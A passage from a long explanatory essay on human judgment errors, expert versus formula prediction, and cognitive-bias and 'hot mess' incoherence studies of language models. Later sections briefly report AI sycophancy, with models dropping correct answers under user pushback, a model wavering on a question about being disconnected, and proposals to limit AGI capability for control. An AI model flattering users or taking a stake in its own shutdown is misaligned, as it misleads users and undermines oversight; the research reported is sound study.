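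Other experiments concern base rates, meaning how common something is before one looks at the particular case. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that comes out positive in 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? If the test catches every case, out of 1,000 people one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 per cent.

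Biases are errors that lean in one direction, but human judgments also vary from person to person when they should agree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation noise, and they describe a test of it in their book *Noise* (2021). An insurance company gave several of its underwriters the same case files and asked each to set a premium. For a typical pair of underwriters, the two premiums differed by 55 per cent of their average, as $7,250 and $12,750 do. The company's executives had expected a difference of around 10 per cent. When two premiums for the same case are that far apart, at least one must be far from the correct premium, whatever that is.

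### The dispute over what the errors show

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that results like these make people look worse than they are. One of his arguments is that people handle counts much better than percentages or the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman had found this effect themselves when they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had a heart attack. The second figure can't exceed the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25 per cent, and to 11 per cent when the students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later reworded the Harvard disease problem to use counts, and about three-quarters of their students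 solved it, compared with about one in eight for the original wording.

Gigerenzer also objects to how experimenters choose their questions. In a typical study of overconfidence, people say which of two cities is larger and how sure they are, and they are right less often than their confidence implies. But experimenters may pick pairs with surprising answers. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues drew German cities at random in 1991, most of the overconfidence disappeared, which fits the idea of ecological rationality.

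Tversky and Kahneman thought the different everyday meanings of "probable" explained only part of the effect. Students may reasonably have taken the question to be which description of Linda was more informative or more plausible. But when students were asked instead which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. When the doctors were asked how they had understood their question, 60 out of 62 rejected the reading that would have justified their answers. Another group of doctors, shown their own answers, mostly seemed surprised and dismayed.

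In *The AI Enthusiast's Fantasy*, Larson (2025) objects more generally that research on bias assumes a kind of rationality suited to "small worlds" such as poker, where the rules are known and a best move exists. He thinks this leads researchers to underrate people who have to act without either. This is a fair warning about some of the research. There was no formula for the right response to the Russian build-up in 2021, and an analyst who broke a law of probability in her reasoning might still have understood the situation very well. But the answers about Linda and Poland are mistakes even in an uncertain world, because an invasion followed by a diplomatic break is one way for a diplomatic break to happen, and so can't be the more likely of the two.

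In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a commentary on a 1996 exchange between the two sides, Collins thinks Gigerenzer is strongest when he says that the proposed mental shortcuts need closer examination, and has less sympathy for his attempt to discredit the findings. That seems about right, and Kahneman's later account leaves room for both sides. *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* says that intuitive answers come to mind easily, and that people correct them only when they also think of the relevant rule. Counting cases among 100 men brings the rule to mind, but reading about Linda does not. On this view, most people can avoid the error but do not do so reliably.

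The conjunction and base-rate errors are therefore real and affect experts, but a change of wording can remove many of them. People who assess a possible war seldom get the helpful wording, which asks how many cases out of 100 had a given outcome, because an event like the invasion of February 2022 happens only once. The evidence for noise hardly depends on the dispute over wording, because the underwriters disagreed about premiums, which they work with every day.

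These percentages don't measure how often people make errors in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, and that studying illusions does not imply that people are inept. One has to look at real predictions to find out how much human error reduces accuracy.

### Simple formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the information and forms a judgment. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule or equation combines the information. Meehl found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, and the expert did better in hardly any of them. More than four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)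 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method almost always did as well as the clinical method or better.

The advantage is smaller than this record suggests. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate than expert judgment on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and in the rest neither had much advantage.

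Some of the formulas that beat experts were models of the experts' own judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. On average, the equations' outputs still correlated better with the diagnoses (0.31) than the psychologists' ratings did (0.28).

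An equation that copies a psychologist's ratings can be more accurate than the psychologist because it keeps only the regular policy behind them, such as the weight given to a high score on a certain scale. It discards the scatter caused by fatigue, mood or the previous patient, along with any real insight into unusual cases. The equation is therefore more accurate whenever the scatter reduces accuracy more than the insight improves it. Suppose the policy correlates 0.50 with the truth, and the psychologist's ratings correlate 0.90 with the policy. If the departures from the policy are pure scatter, the ratings will correlate only 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 with the truth.

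The policy itself may add little accuracy either. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that equations with random weights also outperformed real judges, provided that each variable counted in the right direction. His later paper *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes an admissions committee whose assessments of graduate students correlated 0.19 with later faculty ratings. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48. It also did better than a sum whose weights were estimated statistically from half the students and tested on the other half. However, the faculty could rate only the students whom the committee had admitted. Excluding the applicants it had judged worst narrows the range of its assessments and probably lowers their correlation with later success.

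Simple addition outperformed the experts in these studies. People chose the variables and knew whether each should raise or lower the prediction. The formulas had no understanding of patients or students, and their advantage was consistency, since they treated the same evidence the same way every time. An organisation could therefore close much of the gap between an ordinary expert's judgment and a better one with pencil and paper, without superior intelligence. The results also count against the theory, which Atreides holds, that people fall back on biased shortcuts because modern systems exceed their mental capacity. The committee combined three numbers badly, though that task is well within anyone's capacity.

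A formula can leave out a decisive fact, as Meehl himself illustrated. If an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. An expert who overrides a formula only in such cases will beat it, but in practice experts see exceptions too often.

### Judges and bail

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial make this kind of prediction many times a day. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City to predict who would fail to appear in court. Comparing it with the judges was difficult because when the algorithm would free someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done if released.

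They solved this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since the courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. The other 80 really were released, so the researchers know how each one behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These estimates come from simulations, which assume that the judges' aim was to prevent such failures, so releasing a mother because her children needed her would count as a mistake.

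Many courts now show judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied pretrial release decisions in one of the first American cities to do this. They estimated how much misconduct detained defendants would have committed by extrapolating from judges who released more people. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse. On average, overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random.

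But the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues repeated Goldberg's test by building a model of each group's decisions from the information in the file. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg would have expected, but the better judges did better than theirs. The better judges must have been using something that was not in the file, and in a survey they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an address in another state, and became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a violent crime. Some people evidently do recognise important facts that a model leaves out, so the average expert is a poor guide to what human judgment can achieve.

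### The best human forecasters

The best evidence of how well the most skilled humans can forecast world events comes from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams predicted, for example, whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament. After each year they picked the most accurate 2 per cent and called them superforecasters.

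If you rank thousands of forecasters after one year, some will be at the top by luck, and their scores should fall back the next year. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 per cent of the superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck played only a small part in their results. In one comparison, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead. Most superforecasters were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, and they had no access to secret information.

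The project also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to test what helped. A training course of about an hour, which covered base rates among other things, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. Forecasters who worked in teams were 23 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone. Later research on the tournament, which Angelova and colleagues cite, suggests that these measures worked mainly by reducing noise. The same biases that looked stubborn in the Linda problem therefore did not stop people from getting much better at forecasting when they had a little instruction, some colleagues and regular scores.

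This benchmark is limited because the volunteers were unusually keen and the questions had clear answers within about a year. We can learn little from a superforecaster's record about who would have thought to ask the questions, or who could predict what will happen in thirty years.

### A person, a team or an institution

The tournament also shows that whether machines forecast better than humans could depend heavily on which humans they are compared with. A machine could beat the average of a crowd of individuals and still be well behind the best team. According to Tetlock and Gardner, teams of ordinary forecasters beat that average by about 10 per cent. Prediction markets, where people buy and sell bets on an event and the price serves as a forecast, beat those teams by about 20 per cent. Teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30 per cent.

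The tournament suggests that giving a hard problem to a group of people can help, even though they all have human limitations. Atreides thinks that handing such a problem to consultants achieves little because they share those limitations, but in a team or a market, people's errors partly cancel, and someone who spots a mistake can correct it or profit from it.

Science works in a similar way over longer periods. In a 2015 report, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and got a statistically significant result in only 36 per cent of them, against 97 per cent of the originals. That is an embarrassing record for the individual studies, but scientists exposed it themselves. Anna Dreber and colleagues had also let researchers bet on which of 41 of these findings would hold up, and the market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 71 per cent of them. Institutions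 fail too, especially when their members share an assumption or an incentive. The states that divided up the Colorado River allocated more water than it reliably carries, although they had plenty of people to check the calculations.

The claim about psychology should be judged by comparison with an individual, and for individuals the premise that human judgment falls short is well supported. People working alone and unaided make predictable errors about probability and treat like cases differently. But a superintelligent system trying to outmanoeuvre a government would face rivals with teams, markets, formulas and software, including other AI systems. Studies of lone experts provide very little evidence about how much better than these rivals a system could do.

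Institutions also need time to correct errors. Psychologists took decades to discover which of their findings were unreliable, and a prediction market needs enough informed traders before its price is a useful forecast. A government that expects an invasion within days has to rely on whatever judgment it can assemble by then, which may be closer to a few tired analysts' than to a superforecasting team's.

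## Whether a machine can be free of bias

The argument for machine rationality assumes that a machine can avoid the systematic errors of human judgment. Whether that is true depends on what "bias" means, because the word has three senses in this debate and a machine might be free of bias in one sense but not in another.

So far, "bias" has meant cognitive bias, which covers mistakes such as ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Statistical bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate a method would give over many samples. An inductive bias is an assumption that lets a learner generalise beyond its data. Expecting a bridge that held yesterday to hold today relies on an inductive bias, and few people would call that irrational.

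### Why every learner needs assumptions

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no inductive bias could never go beyond the cases it had seen. An analyst who wants to learn which signs precede an attack might track field hospitals, fuel convoys and cancelled leave. Each is either present or absent, so there are eight combinations. A rule labels each combination "attack" or "no attack", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

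Past crises have shown her five of the eight combinations. She discards every rule that gets any of them wrong, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules. For any combination she has not seen, four of these rules predict an attack and four predict none, whatever happened in the first five. If she treats the rules as equally good, she has no basis for predicting either outcome. To make a prediction, she has to prefer some rules to others, perhaps those that depend on a single sign, and the five cases alone cannot justify that preference.

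In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved more general results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. All learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data when their performance is averaged over every possible rule, with each rule given the same weight. So a method that does better than another under some rules must do worse under others.

A machine may still learn better than a person. The theorems give equal weight to every possible rule, and nearly all of those rules are patternless. Only six of the analyst's 256 rules depend on a single sign. In a world picked at random from all the possibilities, nobody could learn anything about the future from the past. The actual world has regularities, such as armies needing fuel and today's weather resembling yesterday's, so a learner whose assumptions fit them will outperform one whose assumptions don't. The theorems do rule out a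 learner that is best in every conceivable world. A superintelligence would therefore need assumptions too, and to outperform people it would need better ones than theirs.

The AI safety company Conjecture argues in *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022) that each human bias exploits some regularity in the world, and that evolution built general intelligence by accumulating enough of them. People then passed on know-how between generations, it argues, by using biased intuitions about whom to trust and imitate. On this account, science works in a similar way. Darwin built his theory from the similarities between species and a vague sense that the world was very old, long before anyone understood the molecular mechanism.

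The argument about hunches is persuasive, and discovery probably does depend on backing ideas before the evidence compels them. But Darwin's success was chosen as an example in hindsight. The physicist Lord Kelvin had a strong hunch about how the Earth had cooled, and it led him to estimate an age for the planet that was at least a hundred times too low. Conjecture also conflates two senses of bias. A preference for explanations that cover many species is a useful assumption, but judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is a mistake in any environment. Even if minds need many specialised assumptions, a machine's could differ from those that evolved in small groups of primates.

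### When a biased estimate is better

Statistical bias can also be worth having. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the learner had happened to see a different sample. Irreducible noise is scatter in the outcomes themselves, which no method can remove. (It is not the same as noise in Kahneman's sense, which is scatter in people's judgments.)

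Suppose a shipping company wants to predict next week's delay at a port. The true long-run average is 50 hours, and weekly delays vary independently around it with a variance of 100. One planner predicts the average of the past few weeks at this port. Another predicts the midpoint between that average and 46 hours, the figure for all ports in the region. The second planner's method is biased because its predictions average 48 hours, which is 2 hours too low.

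| Weeks of data | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Port average | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 | Halfway to regional figure | 4 | 6.25 | 100 | 110.25 |
| 100 | Port average | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 | Halfway to regional figure | 4 | 0.25 | 100 | 104.25 |

With four weeks of data, the biased method has the lower error because halving the weight on the port's own record cuts the variance to a quarter. From 19 weeks on, the unbiased method has the lower error.

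Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this decomposition in 2009 to explain why simple rules of thumb sometimes predict better than sophisticated methods. One of their rules, take-the-best, predicts which of two cities is larger by checking clues, such as whether a city is a state capital, in order of reliability. It stops at the first clue that separates the two and ignores the rest. Ignoring information introduces bias, but the rule has so little to estimate that its variance stays low. On small samples it often beat regression, neural networks and decision trees. Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite a study by Victor DeMiguel and colleagues that compared dividing money equally among assets with methods that calculate an optimal mix. With 50 assets, a standard optimising method would need about 500 years of monthly data before it could be expected to do better than equal shares.

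Such results would only partly hold for a learner with far more data than any person has. Variance shrinks as data accumulate but the bias of a fixed rule doesn't, so the simple rule gradually loses its advantage. A good learner can also adjust over time. The second planner, for example, could rely on the regional figure in the first month and gradually drop it. Very large neural networks further weaken the case for simplicity. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that error on new cases can start falling again once a network is larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. The decomposition still holds for such networks, but a more complicated model does not necessarily have higher variance.

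However, a lot of data about the world can include very little about the case at hand. A system trained on every history book would still have only a few examples of nuclear-armed leaders deciding to invade a large neighbour. In the investment example, most of the 500 years of data would describe economies that no longer existed. Less-is-more results are therefore most likely to persist for rare events and changing conditions, including many of the events that worry governments. A machine with broad knowledge could still gain an advantage there by making better use of similar cases. For example, if the second planner had found a group of ports averaging 49 hours instead of 46, the squared bias would have fallen from 4 to 0.25.

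### Tests of cognitive bias in language models

Most machines that people can test for cognitive bias today are language models. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it on example answers and human ratings so that it works as an assistant (fine-tuning). Either stage could pass on human mistakes.

In early tests, language models seemed to reason like humans. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, classic psychology problems. In one, it made the common human error of judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that earlier GPT models made errors on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, but that these errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The models' training text may have included the famous problems, so later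 researchers wrote new ones. For *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues created 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and ran them on 20 models.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) uses 30 management scenarios from that collection to test whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are less biased. Each scenario has a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature added. In tests of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, the neutral version might ask a manager how much of a budget to allocate. The other version would first ask whether she intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The score is the shift in the answer between the two versions as a fraction of the answer scale, and it is positive if the shift is in the same direction as in people.

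Kraishan ran the scenarios on seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale, and appeared in every model (d = 1.89, a very large standardised effect). Framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or losses, averaged −0.336, so the models reacted strongly to the wording but in the opposite direction from people. The reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed flat as its reasoning grew from nothing to about 600 tokens (word fragments). An instruction to restate every number in the question slightly reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but with so few scenarios that could be chance.

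Five scenarios per bias is a small sample, and none of the models reasoned at great length. A score in the opposite direction to the human bias is also not always an error. The models scored far below zero on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but Kraishan points out that anyone who maximised expected value would also score far below zero on those items.

Newer models did better on problems with a definite answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. On the questions that resembled the disease problem most of the Harvard doctors got wrong, the models came very close to the right answers when asked for a single estimate.

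Jhang also told the models that an irrelevant number came from a random generator. The number hardly affected the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but those of the small open model Qwen3-8B moved almost as far as the number did. Kraishan found that every model anchored, but on a different kind of task. Jhang asked about facts, many of which the stronger models already knew, while Kraishan's managers had to choose a figure with no correct value to recall. An arbitrary number can more easily influence that kind of judgment, which includes most judgments about a looming war.

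A combined statement cannot be more likely than either of its parts. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 broke this rule in 18.8 per cent of judgments, compared with 58.5 per cent for people. In Jhang's own tests, four of the model configurations rated the combined statement 2 to 3 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, when the statements appeared in separate conversations than when they appeared together. Similarly, students trained in statistics made fewer errors on the Linda problem when the comparison was obvious.

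The clearest results on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and on overconfidence come from older models. In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to questions in mathematics and medicine. In about 15 per cent of cases the challenge led a model to a wrong answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had earlier traced sycophancy partly to fine-tuning, because people sometimes rate a well-written answer that agrees with them above a correct one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, meaning it was right about as often as its probabilities implied. Fine-tuning made its calibration considerably worse. The size of these effects has probably changed since, but developers who train models on human approval still have to guard against both.

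### Moral choices and the source of the bias

Research on moral advice suggests that training can exaggerate a human bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models favoured inaction even more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which the people did not. Such a model may advise a user against reporting a colleague, but also advise against keeping quiet if the user asks about that instead. According to PsyPost, these patterns held across different models, ways of asking and kinds of dilemma.

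To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on human choices in psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from the chatbot fine-tuning and not from the pretraining text.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that models' biases followed their pretraining more closely than the instructions used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Grouping the models by pretraining matched the similarities in their biases better than grouping them by instructions, with scores of 0.104 and 0.028. Both scores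 are low on a scale that runs up to 1, so even the better grouping was loose.

The two findings are compatible, because Itzhak and colleagues compared one kind of fine-tuning with another, while Cheung and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with one that had not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also had an effect in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Pretraining apparently influenced the direction of each model's bias, and fine-tuning made the bias pronounced. The models were small and old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the two stages contribute to the biases of current systems.

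Engineers could presumably train a model out of omission bias, but *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions whether the result would be neutral. If a self-driving car can either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or swerve and hit one, neither choice is neutral, and whoever corrects the bias has to decide which outcome is right. The paper adds that human biases often serve people well in context. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because the alternatives are worse, and a patient who responds to that wording is picking up useful information.

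The objection holds for moral dilemmas, where people disagree about the standard itself, but it is weaker for sense-making. Probability theory shows that a conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts, and events eventually show whether a forecast of war was accurate.

### Can rationality stand alone?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that pure rationality can exist apart from the emotions and cultural biases that shape human thought. Human intelligence seems to be an integrated system in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense depend on one another. She thinks people ignore this when they predict superintelligent machines with superhuman ingenuity but no common sense, such as one that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

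Some clinical evidence also suggests that good decisions depend on emotion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence test scores intact, and who then made ruinous decisions in ordinary life. But these cases only show how human brains work, and can't show that every possible mind must work the same way.

On the weak reading of the claim about superintelligence, a machine only has to make fewer errors than the best people and institutions, and it could do that even if it remained quite irrational. The formulas that Grove and Meehl reviewed had no emotions, and they almost always predicted at least as well as the experts did. A defender of Mitchell's view could answer that people had chosen the variables, so the formulas depended on human common sense. That seems fair, and language models depend on it too,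 because they learn from human writing. That writing also contains human mistakes, so a developer might be unable to give a model the common sense without some of the biases. Jhang's results suggest that the two can be separated at least sometimes, since models that had learned from human text made almost none of the usual human errors about base rates.

### Which biases a machine could lack

A machine could most easily avoid the biases that come from limits on human attention and arithmetic. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) argue that an artificial general intelligence need not have these limits. They propose building some of them in to keep such a system from becoming too capable to control.

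Some biases seem to have evolved because one kind of mistake does more harm than another. People shun strangers who look ill, for example, even though most of them are not infectious. They seem to have evolved a false belief because it leads to the right action. A machine could drop the false belief without losing the protection it gives. It could accurately put the chance of infection at 5 per cent and still keep its distance, because catching the disease would be so much worse than missing a conversation.

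Anchoring is a good candidate for a bias that machines inherit from humans. It appeared in all of Kraishan's models, in the same direction as in humans, although nobody has yet traced its source in those models. Sycophancy comes from humans less directly. Raters like agreement, and fine-tuning on their preferences trains models to agree.

Other biases have no close human counterpart. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites work showing that models favour options in certain positions in a list and favour longer answers. People have milder versions of the last two biases, but few human advisers would change their minds about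 a moral dilemma because someone had relabelled the options.

Such errors are easy to correct once someone knows to look for them, for instance by asking the question with both sets of labels and comparing the answers. But an official who has learned to distrust an analyst's favourite theory could easily overlook them, because a checklist of human biases would not include the lettering of the options and the official has no other reason to suspect it.

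## Whether more capable systems are more consistent

The argument for machine rationality assumes that more capable models would be more consistent, for example that they would be less likely to change an answer because someone relabelled the options. People use "consistent" for at least three qualities. A model is repeatable if it gives about the same answer each time it gets the same question, coherent if its answers to different questions fit together, and steady if it keeps pursuing one aim through a long task.

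A model can have one of these qualities without the others. If it always gives a 60 per cent chance of an invasion and a 60 per cent chance of no invasion, its answers are repeatable but incoherent. Another model might give 30 and 70 per cent in the morning, then 50 and 50 in the afternoon, which is coherent each time but not repeatable. Neither result shows whether the model would still be monitoring the border after a week if told to do so for a month.

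Researchers have used "coherence" for all three, which partly explains why some report that it grows with capability and others that it shrinks.

### The hot mess theory

In an essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted the assumption, made in many arguments about dangerous AI, that a machine would relentlessly pursue a single goal. He argued that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. His hot mess theory of intelligence holds that behaviour generally becomes less coherent as intelligence increases.

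His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence and another six ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Entries that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence, including when living things, AI models and organisations were considered separately. The rankings were a few people's opinions, so the survey is more useful for suggesting the hypothesis than for testing it.

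### Splitting a model's errors

Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues later tested the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had each model attempt the same questions many times. They then used the bias-variance formula to separate the error that comes from repeating a mistake from the error that comes from varying between attempts. Error-incoherence is the second part as a share of the whole:

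error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The ratio describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many, so a model can become both more accurate and more incoherent in this sense. The table shows four made-up models answering multiple-choice questions. The scoring treats each attempt as giving the chosen option a probability of 1, so the Brier score, summed over all the options, is 0 for a right choice and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the score of the model's average answer, and variance is how far its attempts scatter around that average.

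| Model | How it answers | Attempts right | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On every question, picks the same wrong option 9 times in 10 | 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| B | On every question, is right 8 times in 10 and otherwise picks two different wrong options | 80% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 85% |
| C | On every question, is right 19 times in 20 and otherwise picks one wrong option | 95% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 95% |
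| D | Gets 95 questions in 100 right every time and the other 5 wrong in the same way every time | 95% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

Model B is right eight times as often as model A, but its error-incoherence is 85 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for model A. Models C and D are equally accurate, but their error-incoherence scores are almost at opposite ends of the scale. A user could catch most of model C's mistakes by asking the same question twice, but asking model D again would never reveal a mistake.

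Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), bug fixes in real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. In most tests they collected at least 30 attempts per question. When they asked Sonnet 4 a safety question about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

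Their clearest finding was that variance made up more of a model's error on questions where it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

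That comparison deals with difficulty but leaves another explanation open. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any reasoner would show it. A result from Hägele and colleagues also makes it doubtful that longer thinking causes the scatter. When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

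The effect of model size was less clear. The team compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had less error overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on all the questions, but variance shrank more slowly on the hardest ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 models but not for Meta's Llama 3.

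Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They concluded that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance and left its bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Averaging helps with forecasts because a user can request the same forecast 30 times. It helps much less with agents, because an agent can't undo an action such as sending an email and average it with other attempts.

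### The dispute over the paper

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that their paper gives "incoherence" a technical meaning and then draws conclusions that depend on the ordinary one. Suppose a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It rarely makes mistakes, but the paper's measure rates it as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent.

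RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis, because coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For example, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Members of the team replied in the comments on RobertM's post. One reply agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post, which now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. A second reply defended the research and called the link with task length extremely robust. It also argued that a powerful model whose few errors are mostly variance is safer than one whose errors are mostly bias, because if it did pursue a wrong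 goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment.

RobertM seems right about the word, and right that the evidence on size is mixed. The ratio is still useful, because users can reduce scattered errors by averaging, while repeated errors need a different remedy. But we can't use it to judge whether a more capable system has a more consistent view of the world, since model C in the table is far more repeatable than model B and gets a worse ratio.

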